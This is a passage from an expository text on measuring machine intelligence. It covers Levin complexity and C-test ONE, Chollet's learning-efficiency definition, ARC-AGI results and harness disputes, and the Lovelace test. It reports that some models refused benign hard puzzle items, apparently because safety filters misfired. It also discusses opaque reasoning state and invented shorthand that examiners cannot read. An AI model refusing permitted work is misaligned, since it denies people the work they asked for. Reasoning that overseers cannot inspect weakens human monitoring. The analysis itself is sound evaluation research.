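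The team could check such adjustments only inside existing tests, by having the models predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's. On a set of short reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, they correlated with the true rates at only 0.53 to 0.71. The subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated at 0.83 on average, so the models seem to have worsened the ranking of items. For one group of countries, including Singapore, Korea and Egypt, the correlation was close to zero.

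No single base fitted all the dimensions either. One more level of "volume", which reflects how long a task takes, cut the estimated success rate by a factor of about 32, while one more level of spatial reasoning cut it by about a fifth.

Above the human range, the meaning of such a level becomes unclear. With a base of 10, level 10 corresponds to a success rate of one in ten billion, so fewer than one person on Earth would be expected to succeed. With a base of 32, the scale reaches that rate before level 7. An examiner could still write a rubric for level 12 and place a model there, but no human result could show whether the step from 11 to 12 is the same size as the step from 1 to 2. In practice the evidence runs out much earlier. The fits use levels 1 to 5 and tests meant for schoolchildren and the general public, so levels above the human range are linear extrapolations from those data.

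### Inverse problems and the cost of search

In an *inverse problem*, the solver sees the result of a process and must work out what produced it. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product may take years. Astronomers and geologists face inverse problems whenever they infer a cause from its traces. These problems are useful to examiners, who can start from the answer. The examiner picks a rule, runs it, shows the examinee some of the output and asks for the rest. Checking the reply takes no more ability than running the rule.

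That explains how to make items with known answers, but the examiner also needs to know how hard they are. The computer scientist Leonid Levin supplied a measure in 1973. Suppose a solver knows only that some program produces the sequence. It can't run the candidates one after another, because some never stop. *Universal search* runs them all in turns and gives a program of ℓ bits a share of the time proportional to 2^(−ℓ). If the right program needs τ steps, it finishes after a total of roughly 2^ℓ × τ steps. The logarithm of that total, to base 2, is ℓ + log τ. *Levin complexity*, written Kt, is the smallest such sum among all programs that produce the string x:

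Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p) : program p produces x }

For a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps, the length plus the base-2 logarithm of the running time is 30 bits, so universal search finds the program within about a billion steps. Each additional bit of length doubles the number of search steps. Running time matters less, since a program that runs a thousand times longer adds only about ten bits to the sum.

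Universal search eventually finds any program that works, so no solver needs more than about 2^Kt steps, apart from a constant factor. Kt is therefore an upper bound on difficulty, and a solver that already knows something useful can do far better. Kt is also computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. Once an examiner has found a program whose length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is 30 bits, any better program must be shorter than 30 bits and stop within 2^30 steps, so there are only finitely many programs to try.

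The bound doesn't guarantee that an item is hard. Mathematicians have not proved that *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse, exist. A proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, settling the best-known open question in computer science. An examiner who uses inverse problems is therefore relying on a widespread belief that some of them are hard.

### The C-test and the problem of rival rules

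In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado built the original C-test from problems whose difficulty was known in advance. Each item was a series of letters produced by a program in a very small programming language. The researchers searched for the shortest program that produced each series and used it to set the item's difficulty.

The difficulty of a series means little if several answers are equally good. For example, the series a, b, b, c, c fits two rules. One is to write the nth letter n times, which gives c next. The other is to write a once and every later letter twice, which gives d. Both rules are about equally short, so an examinee that answered d would have reasoned as well as one that answered c. The C-test excluded this series because it used only *unquestionable* ones, meaning that no rule of similar length fits the letters shown and predicts a different next letter. Adding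 one more c would rule out the second rule.

Comparing rules by length also gives a practical answer to the old objection that any finite sequence can be continued in endless ways. Some formula continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58, but it is much longer than "add 2", so it doesn't count as an alternative answer.

The length of a rule and the list of competing rules both depend on the reference machine. The original machine was tiny and had no built-in information about the world, so a series such as the months of the year would have required a very long program containing every letter of every name.

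### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo's C-test ONE (2026) keeps the logic but replaces the tiny machine with a language model. A program is now a rule in ordinary English, and running it means giving it to the model and reading the answer.

The length of a program becomes the cost of the rule in bits. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 costs 10. The cost of a rule s after some earlier text t is the sum over its tokens:

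c(s | t) = −Σ log₂ P(token i | t and the tokens before i)

Counting tokens would have been cruder. With a vocabulary of about 100,000, each would cost 17 bits, however predictable it was.

The earlier text matters because an examinee has already seen part of the sequence. Let x be the terms on show and y the hidden continuation. Then the difficulty of the item is

Kt(y | x) = min { c(p | x) + log₂ τ }

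where p is any hint that gets the reference model from x to y, and τ is the number of tokens it generates on the way, reasoning included. If the model continues the sequence with no hint, the first part of the sum is zero.

The rule "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" produces the sequence Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, and gives Albania next. Rival rules can fit the same sequence by listing the five names and then adding any country at all, or by keeping the plain rule but attaching an exception such as "except Albania". The test item is sound only if the plain rule is simpler than all of these by a margin, which Hernández-Orallo set at the complexity of the simplest exception the model can express. A list becomes more complex with each term while the plain rule does not, so showing more terms eventually eliminates the rivals, and more complicated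 rules need more terms shown.

The test uses language models in three roles. The *composer*, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents the rules and their rivals. The *verifier*, the same model in a separate conversation, runs each rule several times to check that it always gives the same sequence. The reference model sets the difficulty and must continue the sequence itself once it has a good enough hint. Hernández-Orallo used three small reference models. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, gave the widest scale.

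In one item, the composer received the theme "months of the year" and a request for one *retrieval* (something to remember) and three *transformations* (things to do to it). It proposed taking each month in turn, reversing its name, keeping the first three letters and adding the month's number, so the sequence begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. The verifier reproduced it without trouble.

The composer then wrote other statements of the same rule, the shortest of which was 128.3 bits on Qwen3-14B. The required margin was 20.6 bits, so any rival of 148.9 bits or less would have blocked the item. The composer's own rivals kept the rule and added exceptions, such as using the whole reversed name for short months. The shortest rival of any kind, which lists the five terms and then continues with a constant, was 159.5 bits, so five terms were enough.

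In the last step, certification, Qwen3-14B received the five opening terms and had to produce the next 20. Without a hint, it treated the letters as numbers and looked for arithmetic differences. With the hint "nth month" (38.4 bits), it got four terms right. With "Month names reversed" (39.5 bits), it got all 20 after generating 1,792 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 1,792 is 10.8, so the item's difficulty is 39.5 + 10.8, or 50.3 bits. The hint omits the three letters and the number because the opening terms already show them.

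Of 151 rules, 107 passed the verifier, 71 of those were unquestionable on Qwen3-14B, and 51 were certified. Examinees saw only the opening terms and had to give the next five correctly in each of three attempts.

### What twelve models scored

The twelve models tested ranged from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest was from September 2026. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67).

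| Difficulty (bits) | Items | Correct, all twelve | Correct, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

An examinee's ability is the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results crosses 50%. Ten of the twelve models also appear in Epoch's index, and the two rankings correlate at +0.76. With ten models that is only rough agreement, but it suggests that a scale built without test-takers ranks existing models in much the same order as one built entirely from their scores. The agreement can't validate the part of the scale beyond existing models, which is the main reason to build such a scale.

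Hernández-Orallo calls that part the *supra-intelligence window*. It starts where an examinee's curve falls below one third and ends at the hardest certified item. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, it ran from 190 to 380 bits. That range holds only ten items, of which GPT-5.6 Sol solved two on most attempts. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 3% to 56%, so the data don't rule out that the model would solve more than a third of such items. The clearest result is that all twelve models failed five of the ten items on every attempt.

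The theory behind the measure adds only modestly to its predictions. Dropping the running time changed the correlation from −0.79 to −0.78. The number of characters in the full statement of the rule that needs the fewest bits already gave −0.70, so length alone predicted difficulty fairly well for these sequences. Hernández-Orallo expects running time to matter more in longer tasks, and points out that the number of bits did better than the length of the original rule among the harder items.

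### Whether a weaker examiner is enough

C-test ONE is meant to show that a weak examiner can set and grade hard problems for a strong examinee. Five items support this directly. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the rule behind each one, but neither it nor any stronger model could later recover any of the five rules from the output, on any attempt.

One of the five, at 303 bits, uses the balls in snooker. For the nth term, the rule takes the nth ball in order of value, multiplies n by that value, squares the result, adds up its digits, adds n, reverses the digits of the sum and halves the reversed number if it is even. The fourth ball is brown and worth 4, so 4 × 4 is 16, its square is 256, the digits sum to 13, and adding 4 gives 17. Reversing that gives 71, which is odd, so the term is "brown 71". The examinees saw 60 terms. Nearly all of them continued the colours correctly but got every number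 wrong, and three of the strongest made the same wrong guess. Qwen3-14B, a much weaker model, produced the right continuation once it had the rule, as a patient person could with pencil and paper.

"Weaker" needs qualification. Qwen3-14B only set the costs and carried out rules it was given. Gemini 3.6 Flash invented, verified and marked the problems, and when it took the test itself, it solved 54% of the 71 unquestionable items, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has shown that a composer can examine models close to its own ability, but it is still unknown whether it could examine a far more capable one.

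The gap matters most in the search for rival answers. A composer can check that an answer is consistent by running the rule, but can rule out better answers only by thinking of them, and may miss some. Hernández-Orallo found three certified items with a simpler reading that the composer had overlooked. In one, the opening terms matched "Mary had a little lamb", and the examinees sensibly continued the nursery rhyme. In another, the rule kept only the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but the five terms shown were all below 10, so they looked like ordinary Fibonacci numbers. Removing the three items strengthened the correlation to −0.84.

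These errors came to light because several examinees gave the same "wrong" answer. That method depends on having several examinees of similar ability. If a single, much stronger examinee found a simple pattern that nobody else could see, the examiner would mark its answer wrong and have no reason to look again. The examiner could ask it to state its rule, then check that the rule fits the opening and is simpler than the intended one. The rule would then be a *witness* for the examinee's answer, a short piece of evidence that can be checked by itself. C-test ONE collects only the five terms, not the rule behind them.

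Marking is much safer because anyone can check it by comparing five terms with five others. The scoring model did once give full marks to a wrong answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### What a bit of difficulty means

Hernández-Orallo presents bits as a proper unit with a true zero, in which each additional bit doubles the search. Gemini 3.6 Flash has an estimated ability of 140 bits on this scale, which corresponds to 2^140, or more than 10^42, search steps. No computer has ever taken that many steps, so the model must have used what it saw in the sequence to avoid almost all of the search, or the estimates must be too high. Probably both are true. The figure describes the effort of a searcher guided only by the reference model's expectations, so an examinee's bits can't be converted into the work it actually did.

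Some of the estimates are certainly too high, because finding the hint with the fewest bits would mean trying them all, and the annotating program tried only a few. "Months reversed" would have used 1.5 fewer bits than the winning hint for the months item and would quite possibly have worked, but nobody tried it. Larger errors arise when the reference model lacks relevant knowledge. Two of the ten hardest items needed hints that spelled out whole tables, such as the days of the week alongside building materials from the three little pigs, yet the six strongest examinees solved both items on most attempts. More searching can only lower an estimate, so an item's official difficulty may fall after the test is over.

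Underestimating an item's difficulty would be a more serious error than overestimating it. A short rule can produce output that shows no sign of the rule, as when it applies a standard encryption function to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Such an item would get a low difficulty figure even though nobody could solve it. C-test ONE avoids this mainly because its reference model is too weak to carry out encryption without running code, and so never certifies the item. A more capable reference model, or one that could run code, would remove that protection.

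Changing the reference model changes the figures considerably. The months item has a difficulty of 50.3 bits on Qwen3-14B, 113.5 on the smaller Qwen3-8B and 127.7 on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, because the other two needed the full rule. The ranking of the examinees hardly changes, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the three scales, and abilities on one scale are close to a fixed multiple of those on another. The ranking is much more stable than with Leike and Hutter's reference machines, which could reverse it. But those machines were designed to cause such problems, while these three are ordinary models trained largely on the same kind of text. Only Qwen3-14B certified any of the ten items above 190 bits, so the top of the scale depends on one model.

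Seeing 60 terms of the snooker sequence, one of the hardest items, reduced the number of bits needed to specify the rule by only 12 out of 303. The terms look almost random, so an examinee has little to reason from and would nearly have to guess the rule. A correct answer would be remarkable, but a wrong one would provide little evidence about general intelligence. It would provide none about planning, acting or learning over time, because every item is a sequence.

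Some failures were refusals rather than wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 attempts, and the Anthropic models' refusals were concentrated on hard items, including eight of the ten above 190 bits. Hernández-Orallo suspects that safety filters flagged the sequences as attempts to break the model's rules. He reran the models with a setting that passes refused requests to another model, which then supplied about two fifths of the answers credited to Fable. He counted any remaining refusals as failures. Treating them as missing data left the overall correlation unchanged, but the refusals are a small example of how a score can be low for reasons other than ability.

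### With and without human culture

Human culture makes a language model a less arbitrary reference machine, but it also determines what counts as simple. The Mediterranean sequence is easy for anyone who has seen a map of Europe. For a capable mind that has not, the rule is no shorter than a list of names, and reasoning alone cannot produce the answer, Albania.

The choice matters even among people. One item cycles through star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week, and the examinee has to know that the fifth taste is umami. The composer also considered the four tastes of older Western textbooks and the six of Ayurveda, the traditional medicine of India. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the items are in English and lean towards Western culture, and suggests building versions for other languages with other models. That would help with human variety, but not with an examinee whose concepts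 no human language contains. The bound from universal search doesn't help there either, since translating between the examinee's concepts and ours could add any number of bits. C-test ONE can measure ability beyond ours, provided that the examinee works with our concepts.

Alberto Hernández-Espinosa, Hector Zenil and colleagues published the SuperARC test in 2026. According to Hernández-Orallo, a competitor, the test treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination and removes it by using mostly binary sequences, ordered by algorithmic complexity. It has a fixed stock of sequences and does not require them to be unquestionable. Its main finding is that language models asked for the rule behind a sequence mostly answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence".

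Sequences of zeros and ones are fairer to a mind without human culture, but they make rival rules harder to exclude. Listing a binary digit takes about one bit, so a rule that takes 60 bits to state isn't shorter than a plain list until the sequence is longer than 60 digits. For a shorter sequence, "print the sequence" may be the best answer available, and a model that gives it has not necessarily missed a pattern. The choice of reference machine also matters again, because it determines which binary patterns are simple.

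People also lose the ability to follow some of the problems. Legg and Veness could not understand many of their own longer test programs. Anyone who reads English can follow the snooker rule, work out a term and see where an examinee went wrong, but only because the rule is about snooker, numbers and colours.

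## Measuring how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar task

C-test ONE gives an examinee the same credit for continuing a sequence whether it worked out the rule on the spot or had practised on thousands of similar sequences. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a measure of intelligence must distinguish these cases. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a chosen task through built-in knowledge or enough training data, and that skill is then little evidence of how the system would cope with a task nobody had prepared it for. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

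### Skill and what it cost

Chollet's definition uses Kolmogorov complexity. For any task there is a shortest program that performs it at the required level of skill, and the definition expresses three quantities as fractions of that program's length:

- *Priors* are the part of the program that the system already had before it started on the task.
- *Experience* is the relevant information the system takes in while learning. Repeated examples don't count unless the system has failed to retain what was in them.
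- *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the program that the training examples leave open. It is close to 0 if the final test resembles the training and close to 1 if the training hardly helps.

Without the weights for different tasks and courses of training, the formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Suppose three systems reach the same skill, counted as 1, at a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. For systems A and B, the training examples leave 50 of those bits undetermined, a difficulty of 0.5. A starts with 20 of the 100 bits and learns the other 80 from practice, so it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. B starts with the same 20 bits but forgets most of what it sees and has to take in 480 bits, so it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 4.8), or 0.1. System C's developer built in 90 of the 100 bits. Difficulty depends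 on what a system already contains, so C's difficulty is at most 0.1. Once C has learned the remaining 10 bits, it scores at most 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.1.

Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's definition requires an examiner to know the examinee's history, which can't be learned from its answers alone. No one can calculate the score either, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity and on how much of the examinee's past was relevant to the task. Chollet instead designed a test to limit the prior knowledge and experience that examinees can use, and to keep both roughly equal for everyone. It assumes a small, stated set of priors, gives only a few examples of each task, and uses tasks the examinee should not have met before. The test score is only the number of tasks the examinee solved.

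### Coloured grids and core knowledge

Chollet called the test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. It is now known as ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for *artificial general intelligence*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet runs with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop and others, describes the ARC-AGI series in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each task shows a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the examinee has to apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape or to complete a symmetrical pattern. An examiner marks the answer by comparing it with the correct grid cell by cell, but a match doesn't prove that the examinee found the intended rule.

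The assumed priors come from research on *core knowledge* by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others, who study what infants understand before they have language or schooling. Chollet's list includes objects that persist and collide, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and counting, and simple geometry such as symmetry or being inside something. Since every person has this knowledge, the test should not favour people with more education or from a particular culture. The Mediterranean sequence in C-test ONE would not qualify because it requires knowledge beyond these priors.

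Core knowledge is less parochial than geography, and some of it may be useful to anything that has to move among solid things, but it is still a human starting point. To an examinee without the concept of an object, a full grid would be 900 separate coloured cells. "Keep the largest shape" would be a long, arbitrary rule, and a few examples would not be enough to learn it. The test would record a difference in priors as a failure to generalise, although Chollet's formula would count priors separately. A low score would therefore be weak evidence of low ability, as it would be if the interface were unsuitable.

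The test has a more basic limit for an examinee with alien abilities, because it can reveal only what a machine still lacks compared with people. At the launch of the second version, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that it looks for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, and that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more. The designers discard items that people can't solve, whereas C-test ONE was built to find problems beyond every existing examinee. Using only tasks that people can solve fits the foundation's aim. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and never meant the test to measure minds that exceed or differ from ours.

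### How ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 fell

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By early 2024 the best score was still only about 34%, as *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) recounts, although language models had become more than 10,000 times larger since 2020. The winning method later that year, *test-time training*, reached 53.5% by adjusting a model's internal settings on each task's examples. OpenAI trained o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on the public ARC tasks. In December 2024 o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet called this a "step-function increase" and noted that GPT-4o had scored 5%.

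ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but rules that take more steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 seconds for the earlier version. The best private score in that year's competition was 24.03%, according to ARC Prize (2025). In the results of December 4, 2026, Yi-Chia Chen reached 91.25%, a figure also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in those results passed the 85% required for the grand prize.

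Competitors had to do this without internet access or commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard in twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of a compressed open model each wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another copy revised their answers. Commercial models have scored higher on another hidden set of tasks, where ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

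It is less clear what these scores show about learning. The foundation believes that developers have, deliberately or not, trained recent models on a dense sample of similar puzzles. A model can generate ARC-like tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in a task to the standard ARC colours (3 is green, 6 is magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that the model had learned the format well, but not how much of its score depended on that. In Chollet's terms, developers may have greatly increased the models' experience, which is in the denominator, while the test measured only their skill.

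Much smaller systems show how far skill and efficiency can diverge. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch for an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles, and it solved 44% of a public set. A large commercial model scores twice that after learning from a substantial part of everything people have written. The small model might well score higher on the formula, though nobody can do the calculation. Vakde also notes that every concept in the test puzzles appears in the training puzzles, which lowers the generalisation difficulty and complicates the comparison.

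Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, took the opposite approach and built the knowledge in by hand. Their program has no neural network and searches for short rules using detectors for objects and other core concepts. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with 30 seconds of processor time per task. Unlike with the top-ranked systems, a person can read every step of its reasoning.

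### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. A model receives the instructions "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but nothing explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it.

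Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers banned letters, digits, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also required each game to be new, and tested this with an idea close to Kolmogorov complexity. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. To rule out success by luck, the designers required that a player choosing at random win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for tutorial levels.

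Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for the competition. The foundation made the other 110 games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. It paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game without preparation, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it.

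That is the basis for the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games. It doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the foundation's logs to estimate that the average tester would score 48%. Human results on the earlier versions can be misread in the same way. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on one public set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 64% on another.

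### The score

The score measures how many actions an examinee needs the first time it meets a game. For each level, let a be the number of actions the machine took and h the human baseline, which is the median among the people who completed that level. With four finishers it is the third best. The machine's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline gives 25%. Without the square it would give 50%, which the designers considered too generous. The limit of 1.15 prevents a machine that discovers a two-action trick on one level from making up for poor play elsewhere. (The foundation describes this as a maximum of 115% per level, but the formula applies the limit before squaring, which allows about 132%.)

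Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15, and the total can't exceed the combined weight of the levels completed. A machine that matches people on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth scores 10/15, or about 67%. A machine that finishes the whole game but takes twice as many actions as people on every level scores 25%, so the score is not the percentage of games solved.

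To save money, the foundation also stops a machine once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the median human. In an official test, the machine in the 1% example would be stopped after 50 actions and score zero.

Counting actions is a reasonable way to compare people with programs, because a key press is the same event for both. The count also measures part of the experience in Chollet's formula, the part the examinee gains during the game. It excludes everything the examinee learned beforehand. It also excludes thinking, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

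### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

A *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which decides what it sees, remembers and can do. The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to write. A *provider adapter* uses the developer's own system for managing memory. The best-known results on the games reserved for commercial models are these:

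| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July record comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and most of the later comparisons come from Faisal. ARC Prize lists the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but it must be an adapter score, given the 81.2%.

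Progress was rapid on both measures and in the separate competition, which excludes commercial models. Tufa Labs won that competition with 72.56%, though nobody claimed the grand prize. The top model depends on the measure. Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points with the standard harness but trails GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapters.

### The dispute over memory

The foundation had good reasons for refusing special harnesses at first. A harness designed for these games can contain the strategy the model was supposed to discover, and the test then measures the ingenuity of the people who designed the harness. A harness from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had worked with three public games, and their harness did not reliably help on the rest. The foundation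 also published a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves.

In July, OpenAI objected that the supposedly neutral harness imposed a poor strategy on the model. After every action it discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products. One retains the reasoning, and the other, called *compaction*, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

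The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unsound, because Opus 5 earned its score on the harder hidden games, where Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's main point still holds. The settings contain no advice about the games, so the foundation's evidence against specially designed harnesses doesn't apply to them. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. If a universal test should find the interface in which the examinee does best, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo proposed, the adapter score is the better estimate of what the model can do.

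The case for a common harness is strongest for ranking models. If every developer supplies its own memory system, a difference in scores may come from the model or from the software around it. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings create "a potential parity issue", which he could accept if the settings and costs were clearly reported. A model can also write notes for later use in the standard harness, so part of the difference may come from its skill at keeping notes, which is a real ability. Publishing scores from both setups, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra, lets readers choose the one relevant to their question.

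In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Constantin also notes that with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 percentage points more than it scored at maximum effort without it.

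Constantin concludes that the software mattered more than the amount of reasoning. That is true of this comparison, but the software can't play the games by itself, and in OpenAI's figures for Sol, similar settings raised a weaker model's score only to 38.3%. It is also unclear which part of the adapter helped. With the effort set to "none", there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may have come from a fuller record of the game.

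### Reasoning the examiner cannot read

The adapter makes the test a better measure of ability but harder to monitor. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the adapter preserves "opaque reasoning state" from one request to the next. The examiner's software passes this state back to the model but cannot read it. The examiner can still see every frame and action, but not the reasoning the model is building on.

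ARC Prize had relied on such thoughts a few months earlier in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The team downloaded the recorded reasoning from every public game the two models had played and compared it with a strategy the team had written out for each game. A model's actions alone would often fit several explanations, but its reasoning allowed the team to say why it had failed, for instance because it had settled on a wrong assumption or had not carried a lesson from one level to the next.

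An agent's memory can be both effective and readable by people. Frieder's agent kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and the scripts it could reuse, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. PRO-LONG, a Duke University framework that ARC Prize also describes, gives a model its complete history in a form that both the model and an examiner can search with code. Both designs give an examiner records to check, but neither guarantees that those records contain everything the model relied on.

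Astra's notation is a different obstacle. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, expressed their mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 had already done something similar when it translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

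Chess players and chemists use shorthand all the time, so there is nothing sinister about it. An unfamiliar symbol may stand for a familiar idea, such as "the blue block is against the wall". ARC Prize is unusually well placed to decode Astra's shorthand because its staff wrote the games. They can match each symbol to what was on the screen and check whether their reading predicts the next move. An examiner would lose that advantage with a problem whose rules nobody knew.

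### What 99.9% establishes

Astra must have finished every game to score 99.9%. Players must take the levels in order, so a machine that fails one also misses the last, which is worth the most. In a five-level game, that would remove at least a third of the game's score, or about 0.6 points from an average over 55 games. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. With a working memory, the model could therefore explore unfamiliar games, identify their goals and win them at least as efficiently as ordinary people. Six months earlier, no leading model had scored above 0.5% in the official tests.

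Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called this a "meaningful step change" in a statement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Constantin notes that the foundation does not say Astra is an AGI.

The score does not establish that Astra learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's sense. Astra gained at least as much from each action within a game as people did, but outside examiners cannot measure how much relevant experience a commercial model like Astra already had from training. The public games and their format had been available for months, so a developer could have trained a model on large numbers of imitations. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so, and the hidden games were designed to differ from the public ones.

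Counting actions also leaves out the cost of thinking, which can be substantial. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. Prices are a crude measure of effort, though, and they fall quickly.

Most importantly, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, so the test can't measure further improvement. The score can't distinguish a system that barely exceeds the human baseline from one that could master far harder games, because the formula limits the credit for efficiency and the designers left out any game that people could not finish. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

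## Open problems and paid work as tests

Puzzles that people can finish measure ability only up to a point, so some examiners have instead judged machines by the work they produce, such as a story, a freelance project or a proof of a previously unproven statement. Examiners don't have to write the right answer in advance, but someone has to decide whether the work is good.

### A machine its designers cannot explain

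Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything. It could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing replied that machines do take people by surprise. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, wanted more than surprise, since a machine can surprise its designers simply because they were careless. They also thought that the imitation game encouraged programmers to build tricks. A machine A with a designer H passes their Lovelace test if it meets three conditions:

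- A produces some output.
- The output comes from a process that A can repeat, not from a hardware fault.
- H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced the output from its architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

The third condition requires that humans not understand how the machine did what it did. Being unlike humans hurts a machine in the imitation game but helps it here, because designers will struggle most to explain a system with alien concepts. The test also works against monitoring, since an examiner who comes to understand what the machine did has to fail the machine.

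The verdict depends on what the designers know, so it can change even if the machine doesn't. A machine that passes because its engineers can't explain how it wrote a story no longer passes once they can, and a company could improve its machine's chances by hiring less skilled engineers.

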